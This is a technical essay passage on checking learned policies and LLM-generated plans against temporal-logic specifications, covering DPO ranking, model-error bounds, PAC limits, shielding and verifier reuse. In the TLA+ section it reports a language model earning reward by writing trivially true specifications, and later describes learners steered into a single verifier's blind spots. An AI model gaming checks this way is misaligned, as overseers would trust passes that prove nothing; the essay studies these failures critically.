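The environment model comes from experts or manuals. It lists which traffic situations can follow which, without probabilities. If no such model exists, Yang and colleagues suggest running the automaton in a simulator and ranking answers by the recorded runs, so the ranking is based on a sample of runs instead of a proof.

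### The loss for a pair of answers

The fine-tuning in step 6 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on people's choices and then applied reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the language model directly on the pairs. For a task x with winning answer A and losing answer B, the loss is

−log σ(β m), where m = log [ P(A | x) / P₀(A | x) ] − log [ P(B | x) / P₀(B | x) ].

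P is the probability the language model currently assigns to an answer, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before fine-tuning. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Before training, P equals P₀, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, m becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and at β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The loss falls by the same amount if A becomes half as likely and B an eighth as likely, because it depends only on the relative change. Training can therefore reduce the probability of a bad answer without raising that of the good one.

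The loss is also the same whether A satisfies one more formula than B or ten more. If both satisfy the same number, neither is preferred, so the pair provides no training signal.

### One pair, worked through

Yang and colleagues print two answers to the right-turn task. One comes from before fine-tuning and the other from after it, so they were not a training pair, but they show how the ranking works. After rephrasing and shortening, the steps are roughly these:

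| Step | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe the traffic light | Observe the traffic light |
| 2 | If it is green, go straight | Check for a car from the left and a pedestrian at the right |
| 3 | Observe whether a car is coming from the left | If there is neither, turn right |
| 4 | If there is no car, check for a pedestrian at the right | – |
| 5 | If there is no pedestrian, turn right | – |

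One of the 15 formulas is

Always ( car from left ∨ pedestrian at right → ¬ turn right ),

where ∨ means "or" and the arrow means "implies". The first automaton breaks it. NuSMV's counterexample is a run in which no car is coming at step 4, so the automaton moves on to step 5. The light then turns red and a car arrives from the left. Step 5 tests only for pedestrians, so the automaton turns right in front of the car. The second automaton tests for both dangers in the step in which it turns, and it satisfies all 15 formulas. In a training pair, the second answer would be A and the first would be B.

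Yang and colleagues argue that a person inspecting the instructions would hardly notice this case. But the language model's original fifth step was "If it is safe, turn your vehicle right," and the rephrasing reduced "safe" to the absence of a pedestrian. A human driver would also have looked for cars, so the fault arose at least partly in the rephrasing.

The printed NuSMV code has further problems. For the first answer, it checks for a car coming from the right instead of the left. For the second answer, it sets the action one step after the observation, so a car can arrive in between and break the rule, unless the environment model excludes this.

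Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rephrasing can introduce mistakes, and they want fine-tuning to make these rarer too. A higher count after training may therefore mean that the advice is safer or only that it is easier to convert. Converting a sample of answers by hand would help separate the two, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

### What counting rules rewards

The paper mentions only one broken formula for the first answer, but the same counterexample breaks two more from the full list. When a car is coming from the left, one forbids any turn and the other forbids turning right at a red light. This one mistake therefore loses three points, while driving straight at a pedestrian on a green light loses only one, provided the car stops at some later time.

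Counting satisfied formulas also favours a car that does nothing. Only three of the 15 formulas require the car to move, so a parked car satisfies at least 12, or 80%. One of those three applies only at stop signs, so at a traffic light with no stop sign the parked car satisfies 13. The first right-turn answer satisfies at most 12, so it would rank below the parked car. The fine-tuned model evidently didn't learn to stay parked, since its printed answers do make the turns. But the percentage of satisfied formulas is hard to interpret when a plan that does nothing scores at least 80%.

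The ranking also discards the counterexample. NuSMV identifies the step where the first answer goes wrong and the situation in which this happens, but DPO receives only the two texts and which one won. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, so the loss penalizes the whole losing text, including the harmless instruction to watch the light. The language model therefore needs many training pairs to learn which differences matter. The algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues, by contrast, searches the failing paths for a single decision to correct.

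### Results on driving tasks

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, on about 3,000 pairs. They saved a copy of the model every 20 passes through the data and checked each copy's answers against the 15 formulas. The average share of formulas satisfied rose from about 60% (nine) to about 90% (13 or 14), so an answer from the fine-tuned model still violates one or two. The share rose both for tasks in the training data and for tasks left out of it.

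Yang and colleagues also ran the automata in the CARLA driving simulator and measured how often the recorded runs satisfied each of the first five formulas. All five percentages were higher after fine-tuning. They conclude that simulation can replace model checking when no environment model is available. Both measures improved, but this does not show that they would rank a given pair the same way, which training on simulator results would require.

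They expect the language model to overfit somewhat to driving knowledge and vocabulary, and they welcome this because they think it gives "stronger guarantees" that answers meet critical rules. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this, since the model can still write an answer that breaks a rule.

Overfitting also has a downside, which Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) later measured in *LAD-VF*. The team, which includes three of the same researchers, reran the 2023 method to compare it with a new one that rewrites the prompt and leaves the language model unchanged. They optimised for an outdoor driving robot and then tested on two other robots with different rules. The table gives the average share of rules satisfied over 20 tasks per robot.

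| Method | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on ranked pairs | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LAD-VF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

On the new robots, fine-tuning did better than putting the rules in the prompt, so some of what the language model learned carried over, but it did worse than giving the model a few examples written by people. The exact figures may not be reliable, because putting the rules in the prompt scored 0.45 here and only 0.013 in another test of driving tasks in the same paper.

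### Training only on plans that pass

The Texas group had already changed both the conversion and the ranking in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, the language model writes a short robot program instead of English steps. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, and fixed rules turn each "if" or "while" into part of an automaton. The language model no longer has to rephrase its own answer, but the rules cover only certain program structures, and someone must still match each robot function to a term in the specification.

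They also stopped scoring plans by the number of formulas satisfied. A plan enters the training data only if it satisfies every formula, and the language model then learns to imitate these plans. A high score can therefore no longer offset a serious violation. But a plan with one small fault is now excluded just like a plan with ten, and a task adds no training data if none of its sampled plans pass.

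After fine-tuning on 100 examples with three driving rules, the probability of satisfying each rule rose to nearly 100%. Including one example in the prompt worked equally well without fine-tuning, so the main advantage of fine-tuning is that nobody has to write the example. On two other robots, the probability of satisfying the rules rose by an average of 30%. In the later table, fine-tuning also helped on new robots, though less than on the original one.

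### Rewards for agents that use tools

More recent work replaces the ranking with a graded reward. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, train language-model agents that call external tools, such as a search program. The specification states how the agent should proceed, for instance that every search must eventually lead to a citation. Each constraint has a weight, and the score of a finished run is

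1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints).

The weights remove the assumption that all rules matter equally, but someone has to choose them, and the score is still a sum. In one of the paper's examples, the weights total 46.5, so breaking a constraint of weight 1 lowers the score by only about 2%, however serious the violation is.

Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several runs for the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Half of the reward is for compliance, a quarter for a correct answer and a quarter for similarity to a model solution. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 300 examples with simple arithmetic tools, then tested it on other tasks.

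| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures not seen in training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Tool names not seen in training | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

These gains transfer better than one would expect if the model had memorised particular procedures. But it is unclear how much the temporal logic contributed, because the other half of the reward favours correct answers and correct call sequences, and the paper doesn't test training without the compliance score. Much larger language models also followed the procedures fairly well without this training. The best of the seven tested had a compliance of 0.909 on the full benchmark and answered 98.9% of tasks correctly.

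AgentLTL's check is also weaker than the one in the 2023 method. It evaluates one finished run, as LfD-STL does for a demonstration, and does not examine what the agent might have done if a tool had returned something else. This makes the method practical for agents without a model of their environment. The record of tool calls also needs no conversion from English.

### When the language model writes the formal text itself

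The language model can also avoid the conversion from English by writing in a formal language from the start. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) has the model write TLA+, a language engineers use to describe distributed systems and the properties those systems should have. A model checker called TLC then explores every reachable state of the described system, within a time limit.

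This creates a new way to cheat, because the language model writes both the system and the property, and can pass every check by writing a property that is always true. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a language model earned reward by writing weak specifications in training with Dafny, a language for verified programs that doesn't use temporal logic. Spencer and colleagues guard against such cheating by altering the property slightly and running TLC again. If TLC finds no violation of the altered property, the output fails.

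They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open language model with 20 billion parameters, on verified examples and then compared two ways of training it further. The first used DPO on 343 pairs of outputs, ranked by how many stages of checking each output passed. The second gave the language model a broken specification, sampled four repairs, and used GRPO to reward those that got further through the checks than the original. Starting from broken specifications helps because the language model learns nothing from either method when all the samples score the same, which often happens if every attempt fails.

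The language model solved four of 30 test problems after the first stage, six with DPO and nine with repair training. Spencer and colleagues conclude that feedback during training is a stronger signal than fixed pairs. But the three-problem difference between DPO and repair training could easily be chance, and the two also used different data.

A verifier can also be used to train the step that converts English requirements into LTL. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) uses verification results as the reward for a language model that does this translation. Compared with supervised training alone, this raised the share of translations with the right meaning by more than 30% in relative terms.

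These rewards still make little use of the counterexample. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) gives the failing path to a second language model, which suggests changes to the LTL formula, but doesn't use the path to train the model that wrote the formula. Spencer and colleagues used TLC's error messages to generate attempted repairs and selected their 42 training examples from these, but their reward depends only on how far an output gets through the checks. When they gave the finished model the error messages and three more attempts at each failed problem, it repeated the same mistakes and solved none of the problems.

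## What does a passed check guarantee?

Passing a model checker proves that this policy satisfies this formula in this model. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner found the policy. But the policy, the model and the formula can each differ from what the designer cares about.

Differences in the policy are easier to avoid and cause less trouble than differences in the model or the formula, but they do occur. Carr and colleagues' proofs cover only the controller extracted from their network. Leung and Pavone's car adjusts the last layers of its network while driving, so a proof about the trained network wouldn't cover the adjusted one.

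### How much does a small error in the model matter?

Suppose the model has the right states but slightly wrong probabilities. A common measure of the error at a state is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the modeled and true probabilities of any set of next states. If the model gives a 0.3 chance of moving from s₁ to the unsafe state, the true chance is 0.32, and the only other next state is the goal, the distance is 0.02. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states, with the policy fixed.

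To see how errors build up, imagine running the model and the real system side by side from the same state. Two distributions at a distance of at most ε share at least 1 − ε of their probability, so one can draw the two next states together in such a way that they are equal with probability at least 1 − ε. The same is true at every later step for as long as the two runs agree. After H steps they are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. An event that depends only on the first H steps can happen in one run and not in the other only if the runs have separated, so

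| P(event in the model) − P(event in reality) | ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε.

The hand-worked chain has a risk of 0.25 and ends within two steps. If each of its two direct moves to the unsafe state is 0.02 more likely, and the corresponding moves to the goal are 0.02 less likely, the true risk is 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.28. This is within the bound of 0.25 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.29.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence in an Approximate Probabilistic Context*, prove a tight bound for pairs of models related in a similar way. Their result also covers continuous models, so it can justify checking a finite abstraction in place of a continuous model.

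### What the bound means for the cart-pole

CEGAL's cart-pole policy for the 10% limit had a risk of 7.2%, but this figure is for a finite model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data. The risk is 0.028 below the limit and the formula covers 200 steps, so the bound guarantees that the policy meets the limit only if ε is at most 0.028 / 200 = 0.00014.

Few sampled models are that accurate. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which

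ln(2/δ) / (2m²)

independent samples are enough to estimate a probability to within m with confidence 1 − δ. For m = 0.00014 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 94 million samples for a single transition probability. Fewer will do if the probability is close to 0 or 1. For comparison, the 2,000 cart-pole demonstrations contain 400,000 steps in all.

Dividing a continuous space into boxes adds another error. The simulated cart moves deterministically, so its exact state and the push determine which box it enters next. A finite model might give that box a probability of 0.7 and a neighbouring box 0.3, because different points in the current box lead to different boxes. From any exact point, the true probabilities are 1 and 0, so ε is at least 0.3 and the bound is useless. The model could still be accurate on average, but this argument can't prove that.

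The bound assumes the worst case, an error of the full ε at every step, always towards the unsafe states. In the hand-worked chain, the error at s₁ added just 0.01 to the risk, because only half of the runs reach that state. An error that shifts probability between two equally risky states adds no risk. So the cart-pole policy may well meet its limit in the simulator, but passing the check doesn't prove that it does.

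A direct test would have taken far less data. By the same inequality, about 2,350 independent runs are enough to estimate the policy's risk in the simulator to within 0.028 with 95% confidence. Zhou and Li ran each policy 5,000 times in the simulator, and counting the violations in those runs would have estimated its risk there to within about 0.02.

### Checking a range of models

Another way to handle model error is to check many models at once. In an interval model, each transition has a range of possible probabilities, and the model checker computes the highest risk that any choice within the ranges allows. At each state, it gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the riskiest next states first, up to their maximums.

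Suppose every probability in the hand-worked chain may be off by up to 0.02 in either direction. In the worst case, s₁ leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.32, and s₀ leads to the unsafe state with probability 0.12, to s₁ with probability 0.50 and to the goal with probability 0.38. The highest possible risk is therefore 0.12 + 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.28. If the policy passes with a risk of 0.28, it passes for every model within these ranges.

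This is only slightly better than the 0.29 from the general bound, but the difference grows with the length of the run. An agent that passes one hazard in 200 steps meets the error at that hazard once, while the general bound counts it 200 times. If the ranges come from data and contain all the true probabilities at once with 95% confidence, the verdict also holds with 95% confidence.

CEGAL could use such a robust check without losing its safety theorem, because the theorem requires only that every policy in the safe set has passed. But wide ranges make good policies fail the check, possibly including the initial one. Galesloot and colleagues' families of POMDPs are also robust models, but they consist of complete alternative models instead of ranges.

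Ranges can account for wrong numbers in a model, but not for states or events the model leaves out. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, checked them partly by static verification and partly by monitoring runs, and then tested the arm on a physical testbed. There, hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

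### Why no amount of data settles "eventually"

If a formula has no time limit, H is infinite, so the bound Hε guarantees nothing. A better proof wouldn't remove this problem, because, as *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) points out, the probability of ever reaching a state can differ greatly between two models whose individual steps are almost the same.

This has serious consequences for an agent that has to learn about its environment from samples. The usual standard for such an agent is a probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm, which must return a policy within a user-chosen tolerance of the best one, with at least a user-chosen confidence. The tolerance, the confidence level, and the numbers of states and actions determine how many samples the algorithm needs. That number can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know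 them.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses two environments to show why "eventually reach the goal" rules this out. In the first, action 1 takes the agent to the goal with probability p, and action 2 takes it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the two actions are swapped. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is, while repeating the wrong one never reaches it.

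Until the agent has left its starting state at least once, its data look the same in both environments. It can only guess, and in at least one of the two environments the guess will be wrong at least half the time. The probability that N samples include no such departure is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the algorithm fails there with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

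For δ = 10%, that is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be smaller still, no number fixed in advance is enough.

Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the formula. This holds even if the algorithm has a simulator that lets it sample any state and action directly. In experiments with existing learning algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

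Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion for safety formulas in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their example amounts to a robot that must stay dry forever and has to choose between a room that never floods and one that floods with a tiny probability at each step. Over unlimited time the second room is certain to flood, so the choice decides whether the robot succeeds with probability 1 or 0. Yet in any fixed number of trials, the robot may never see a flood in either room.

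### Time limits, discounting and extra knowledge

A time limit removes the difficulty by making very rare transitions irrelevant. If the agent must reach the goal within 64 steps and p is one in a billion, even the best policy succeeds less than once in ten million runs, so both actions are within any reasonable tolerance of the best. If p is 0.01, the right action succeeds 47% of the time, so the choice matters. But 500 attempts then have a more than 99% chance of revealing where an action leads.

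Discounting has a similar effect. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show that a PAC algorithm exists if, for every tolerance, there is a horizon after which the rest of the run can't change the score by more than that tolerance. This guarantee covers the number of samples, but not computing time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, everything after the first 459 steps adds at most 1 to a total that can reach 100. "Eventually" fails the condition because a run that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps may still reach it on the next one.

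But discounting changes the task. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an agent with two routes to a goal. The first reaches it immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise never. The second always reaches it, but may take very long. Suppose the second route has a 0.001 chance of arriving at each step, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is 49.5 for the first route and 8.9 for the second, although the second is more likely to satisfy the formula "eventually reach the goal".

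The second route scores higher only if γ is above 1 / (1 + 0.001), or about 0.999. Alur and colleagues describe several translations of LTL into rewards with this weakness. Each preserves the best policy if a parameter such as γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

A guarantee is also possible if the designer knows more about the environment. For instance, if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, trying an action 4,603 times in the two-environment example gives a 99% chance of finding out where it leads. Fu and Topcu (2014) obtain a guarantee in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, where the number of samples also depends on a finite time horizon. Yang, Littman and Carbin explain that this horizon is the time the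 environment takes to reach a steady state, which is generally unknown.

The impossibility results don't contradict the earlier proofs, because CEGAL's formulas have time limits and VEL-∞ starts from known dynamics. The impossibility results also concern the worst possible environment. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms work well in practice without such guarantees, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible.

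### When the formula is wrong

Even with a perfect model, a passed check doesn't rule out dangers that the formula omits, because a verifier treats every state as safe unless its label makes it unsafe. In the cart-pole task, for example, a pole that falls over in the middle of the track doesn't violate the formula. Ji and Filieri's abstraction also counts unvisited states as safe, so a pass may only mean that the agent hasn't yet found the hazard.

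The limit on the probability can also be wrong, since a limit that seems strict for one run may be loose over many. If a policy enters an unsafe state in 5% of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such run in 100 is 99.4%. Keeping that chance to 5% would require a limit of about 0.05% per run. CEGAL's cart-pole policy with a 7.2% risk would be slightly more likely than not to enter an unsafe state at least once in ten independent runs.

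Zhou and Li point out that someone may choose or revise the limit after training, which can make even the expert's policy unsafe. Because the model checker computes the policy's risk, loosening the limit requires no new check, but tightening it may require new training.

Other formulas are correct as far as they go but hold for an agent that does nothing, such as the robot that stays in its first cell. One remedy is to put the task into the formula as well:

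P≤0.05 ( true U≤64 unsafe ) ∧ P≥0.8 ( true U≤64 goal ).

A robot that stands still satisfies the first half of the formula but not the second. CEGAL needs an initial policy that satisfies the whole formula, so standing still would no longer qualify, and most of the effort would go into finding a policy that does.

Rules of the form "if A happens, B must follow" have the same weakness, because an agent can satisfy them by never letting A happen. For example, an agent that never searches satisfies Elkoussy and Perez's rule that every search must lead to a citation. Spencer and colleagues' test can expose some of these empty passes by altering a property slightly and checking whether it now fails.

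### Refining a specification automatically

A formula can also be correct but too vague to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026) address this in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* with a program called AutoSpec, which works with SpectRL, a specification language similar to VEL-∞'s but without endless repetition. A SpectRL formula becomes a graph whose points are regions. Each arrow is the subtask of getting from one region to the next while staying in a safe area.

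An ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy for each subtask. If a policy succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples some of its runs and tries four changes in order:

1. Shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and remove the places where runs became unsafe from the safe area.
2. Add a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to the side from which runs succeeded.
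4. Go through another region that already leads to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that each of the four changes only narrows what the formula allows, so any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. They tested the changes separately in small worlds of connected rooms, each with a fault suited to one change.

| Fault in the original specification | Change | Success before | Success after |
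|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | Smaller target | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | Smaller safe area | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn as one task | Waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting states | Smaller starting region | 40% | 80% |

The last result is hard to interpret. If the 80% refers only to runs from the remaining starting states, the policy may not have improved. The published algorithm also keeps a change only if it raises a subtask's success above a threshold, which the experiments set at 99%. All the figures in the table are below that, so the program evidently used a looser rule.

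On randomly generated maps of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of DiRL, the learning algorithm also compared with VEL-∞, from about 20% to 60%. The average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. With LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over all subtasks at once, AutoSpec failed on a 100-room task because several subtasks had no successful runs from which it could learn the changes.

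AutoSpec can discover a hazard that the user forgot, such as the trap, but only if the hazard stops the agent from completing its task. If a robot can reach its goal by driving over a flower bed, and the formula doesn't mention flower beds, its runs count as successes and don't prompt AutoSpec to change the formula. AutoSpec also can't correct a formula that forbids too much, because every change makes the formula stricter. The proof covers only the relation between the original and refined formulas. The policy's chance of satisfying either one is estimated from 1,000 test runs per subtask.

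### What a pass means for each type of check

The table assumes that the formula is right, since none of these checks can detect that it isn't.

| Check | What a pass means | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking, as in CEGAL | The policy satisfies the formula in the model, including any limit on probability. | The model's states, labels and probabilities must match reality. A robust model allows for a stated range of error in the probabilities. |
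| Abstraction, as in Trainify | Every real run satisfies the formula, provided that the abstraction includes everything the real system can do. | The dynamics must be known, at least to within fixed limits. If the abstraction comes from samples, a pass is evidence and not proof. |
| Falsification, as in Innes and Ramamoorthy's search | The search found no violation. | The result depends on where the search looked and on the accuracy of the simulator. Independent random runs also give an estimate of the failure rate. |
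| Robustness scoring, as in LfD-STL | This one run satisfied the formula, by the margin shown. | The recorded signals must be accurate. The score doesn't cover any other run of the same policy. |

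## How does checking during training differ from checking afterwards?

Checking during training can change which policy the learner finds, how much computation the search takes, and how many accidents happen during training. But a passed exhaustive check proves the same thing about a given policy whether the check runs during training or afterwards.

### Four ways to arrange training and checking

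Suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it raises its speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it the same, then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. It crashes if that speed is greater than the number of cells left. The car starts 5 cells from the wall at speed 3. The learned policy keeps its speed until the wall is at most 2 cells away and then brakes. The car moves to distance 2 at speed 3, then to distance 0 at speed 2. It crashes at the next step because it can only slow to speed 1 and so still has to move one cell.

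The policy brakes too late. At distance 2 and speed 3, the car needs 2 + 1 = 3 cells to stop, even with full braking. The mistake was keeping speed 3 at distance 5. If the car brakes there, it reaches distance 3 at speed 2, and the same policy stops it in time from there.

If the engineer trains first and verifies afterwards, the verifier returns this crash only once the policy is finished, and the engineer then has to decide what to change before training again. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews the tools for this arrangement and classes only three of them as multi-step. The others check single decisions, such as whether a network ever chooses "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. These checks scale best, but they would find nothing wrong with keeping speed 3 at distance 5.

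A second approach keeps the finished policy and repairs it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the failure in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. No action prevents the crash at distance 0 or 2. Braking prevents it at distance 5, so the program changes only the action at that distance and verifies the policy again.

When verification is part of training, the verifier returns a crash it finds to the learner, which computes a new policy for the whole task. The new policy may brake earlier everywhere, even where the old one was safe.

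In shielding, a program called a shield tests each action just before the agent takes it and substitutes another if necessary. One way to build a shield is to first compute the losing set, every state from which a crash is unavoidable. The computation starts with the crash states, adds each state whose actions all lead into the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. The first pass adds distance 0 at speed 2, and the second adds distance 2 at speed 3. The shield then blocks every action that leads into the set, so at distance 5 it makes the car brake.

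| Arrangement | What the check feeds back | Number of checks | Protection while exploring | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, then verify | A verdict, often with a counterexample, for the engineer | One per finished policy | None | There is no usable policy until someone retrains |
| Verify and repair | The states where the action has to change | One after each repair, covering only the affected steps | None during the original training | The program repairs the policy or reports "unknown" |
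| Verify in the loop | A counterexample for the learner | One per round | None from the check itself | The next round starts; some methods end with a safe fallback |
| Shielding | A safe action in place of a blocked one | One computation in advance, then a quick test at every step | Yes, if the shield is on from the first episode and its model is right | The shield overrides the policy |

CEGAL and Trainify cause no accidents during training because they train in a model or simulator, where an engineer who verified only at the end would cause none either. The third row may therefore be surprising, but it matters when the agent learns in the real environment. There, a check between rounds comes too late to prevent unsafe exploration in the round before it. Ji and Filieri's agent, for example, has to enter unsafe states before its verifier has anything to analyse.

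### What a shield costs

Only a shield protects the agent from the first episode onward, but it depends on the danger being known in advance. Jin and colleagues, who developed Trainify, call this a strong assumption, because computing the safe states can take a lot of work. They also point out that shielding covers only safety properties. In the car example, a shield would allow a car that never moves.

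In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch argues that a shield also limits learning to actions that someone has already verified, which may exclude better ones. The agent may also come to depend on the shield. If the shield replaces every dangerous action without signalling this to the agent, training does not teach the policy to stop proposing them, so the engineer must either keep the shield on after training or check the policy separately. Mitsch proposes including each action's safety margin in the reward. The margin is negative if the action makes a later violation inevitable without a fallback, so the car would lose reward for keeping its speed at distance 5, two steps before the crash.

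Some shields do all their computation before the agent acts, and others compute while it is acting. Kresse and colleagues describe a compromise in which offline verification finds the regions where the policy can fail, and the shield is active only in those regions. Marzari and colleagues report that most demonstrations of shielding so far have been in small, discrete environments.

### The case against verifying last

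Jin and colleagues give two reasons for moving the check into training: finished networks are hard to verify, because the verifier's overestimates may leave the result inconclusive, and a fault found at the end takes a lot of work to fix. They also doubt that repeatedly training and verifying a network would solve the problem, since changing its parameters to remove one fault can have unpredictable effects on its other properties.

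Mitsch similarly objects that separating training from verification keeps a policy's developers from using what the proof contains. For instance, a proof that a system can always reach its goal needs either a strategy or a function that measures progress. The strategy could serve as a demonstration for the learner, and the progress function could become part of its reward.

The difficulty of verifying a finished network depends mostly on its type. Trainify's networks are easy to check because they choose one action per box, and a network can have this property without a loop. According to Kresse and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2024) chose the boxes in advance, trained on them, and ran a reachability tool called BBReach afterwards. Trainify's loop adds a way to choose the size of the boxes, which is useful, but less so than making verification possible would be.

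Checking during training can be faster or slower than checking afterwards, depending on how long training and each check take. Suppose training takes 10 hours, a check takes 1 hour, and each finished policy has an independent 25% chance of passing. Retraining from scratch until a policy passes takes (10 + 1) / 0.25 = 44 hours on average. A loop that checks after every hour of training takes 2 hours per round, so it is faster if it succeeds in fewer than 22 rounds. If a check takes 10 hours instead, retraining takes 80 hours on average and each round of the loop takes 11, so the loop is faster only if it succeeds within seven rounds.

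On Zhou and Li's largest grid, a check takes about 23 seconds, so 50 checks take about 19 minutes, a short time to spend on getting a policy that meets its specification. But 50 checks of Trainify's cart-pole, at 3,266 seconds each, would take about 45 hours. Repair programs can save time by resuming the check at the earliest step that a change affects. This is harder after retraining because any part of the policy may have changed.

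Checking after training also leaves the engineer free to use any training method. Checking during training requires a learner that can use the verifier's output, which can restrict the choice of method. CEGAL needs a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and Wang and Zhu's VEL needs a short program in place of a network. Trainify is more flexible, since it changes only the network's inputs and works with several standard algorithms. Even when checking is left until after training, the verifier must support the finished policy. Kresse and colleagues repaired one network by attaching a small correcting network to it, but could not certify the result because their verifier, NCubeV, did not support the combined architecture.

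### When everything depends on one verifier

Another objection to the loop is that the same verifier guides the search and approves the result. Suppose three corridors lead to a goal, all with a hazard, but the verifier's model omits the hazard in the third. A policy trained without feedback might take the first corridor, and the final check would correctly reject it. In the loop, counterexamples steer the learner away from the first corridor and then the second, until it takes the third. The policy then passes with a proof that is valid for the model, even though the real corridor is hazardous.

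The same thing can happen when an engineer retrains a policy, or a program repairs one, until it passes. The danger comes from rejecting many candidates with one faulty model, and a loop rejects more of them. If the first policy from ordinary training passes, nothing has pushed it towards the model's faults.

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across roughly 150 verifiers for robot policies. The easier to obtain and more frequent a verifier's judgements were, the less a high score tended to reveal about the task. They describe three ways to test a verifier: comparing it with human judgements, measuring how well a policy trained on it performs, or searching for inputs where its score is wrong. The last is especially relevant here because a learner in the loop can carry out such a search without anyone intending it.

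A sensible precaution is to check the final policy with a method that wasn't used in training. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a case study of a similar approach, for a robot that hands table legs to a person. The researchers used both formal verification and simulation-based testing to check that the robot lets go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. A second method helps most if it doesn't share the first one's model, because two verifiers whose models omit the same hazard will both miss it.

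### Reusing a test

Repeating an exhaustive check doesn't make it less reliable. If a model checker rejects 49 policies and passes the fiftieth, the fiftieth satisfies the specification in the model just as surely as if it had been checked first, because the result doesn't depend on chance.

Sampled tests are different. Suppose a policy passes if 29 random runs contain no violation. A policy that fails in 10% of its runs has a chance of 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, of passing. For one policy, that may be an acceptable risk. But if a loop tests 20 such policies and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

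1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

So even if the learner never produces a safe policy, the loop will probably report that it has. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) counts falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees than verification, and using it repeatedly weakens its guarantee further.

The calculation assumes fresh random runs for every candidate. The problem is worse if the loop tests every candidate on the same starting states and trains on the failures, because the learner can then correct its behaviour from those states alone. Passing the test is then little evidence that it behaves correctly from other states.

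To fix this, the engineer can use as many tests as necessary to choose a policy, then test the chosen policy once on new runs that had no influence on training or selection. A policy that fails in 10% of its runs then again has only a 5% chance of passing. But if the chosen policy fails this final test and the engineer tries another, the chance that an unreliable policy eventually passes rises again.

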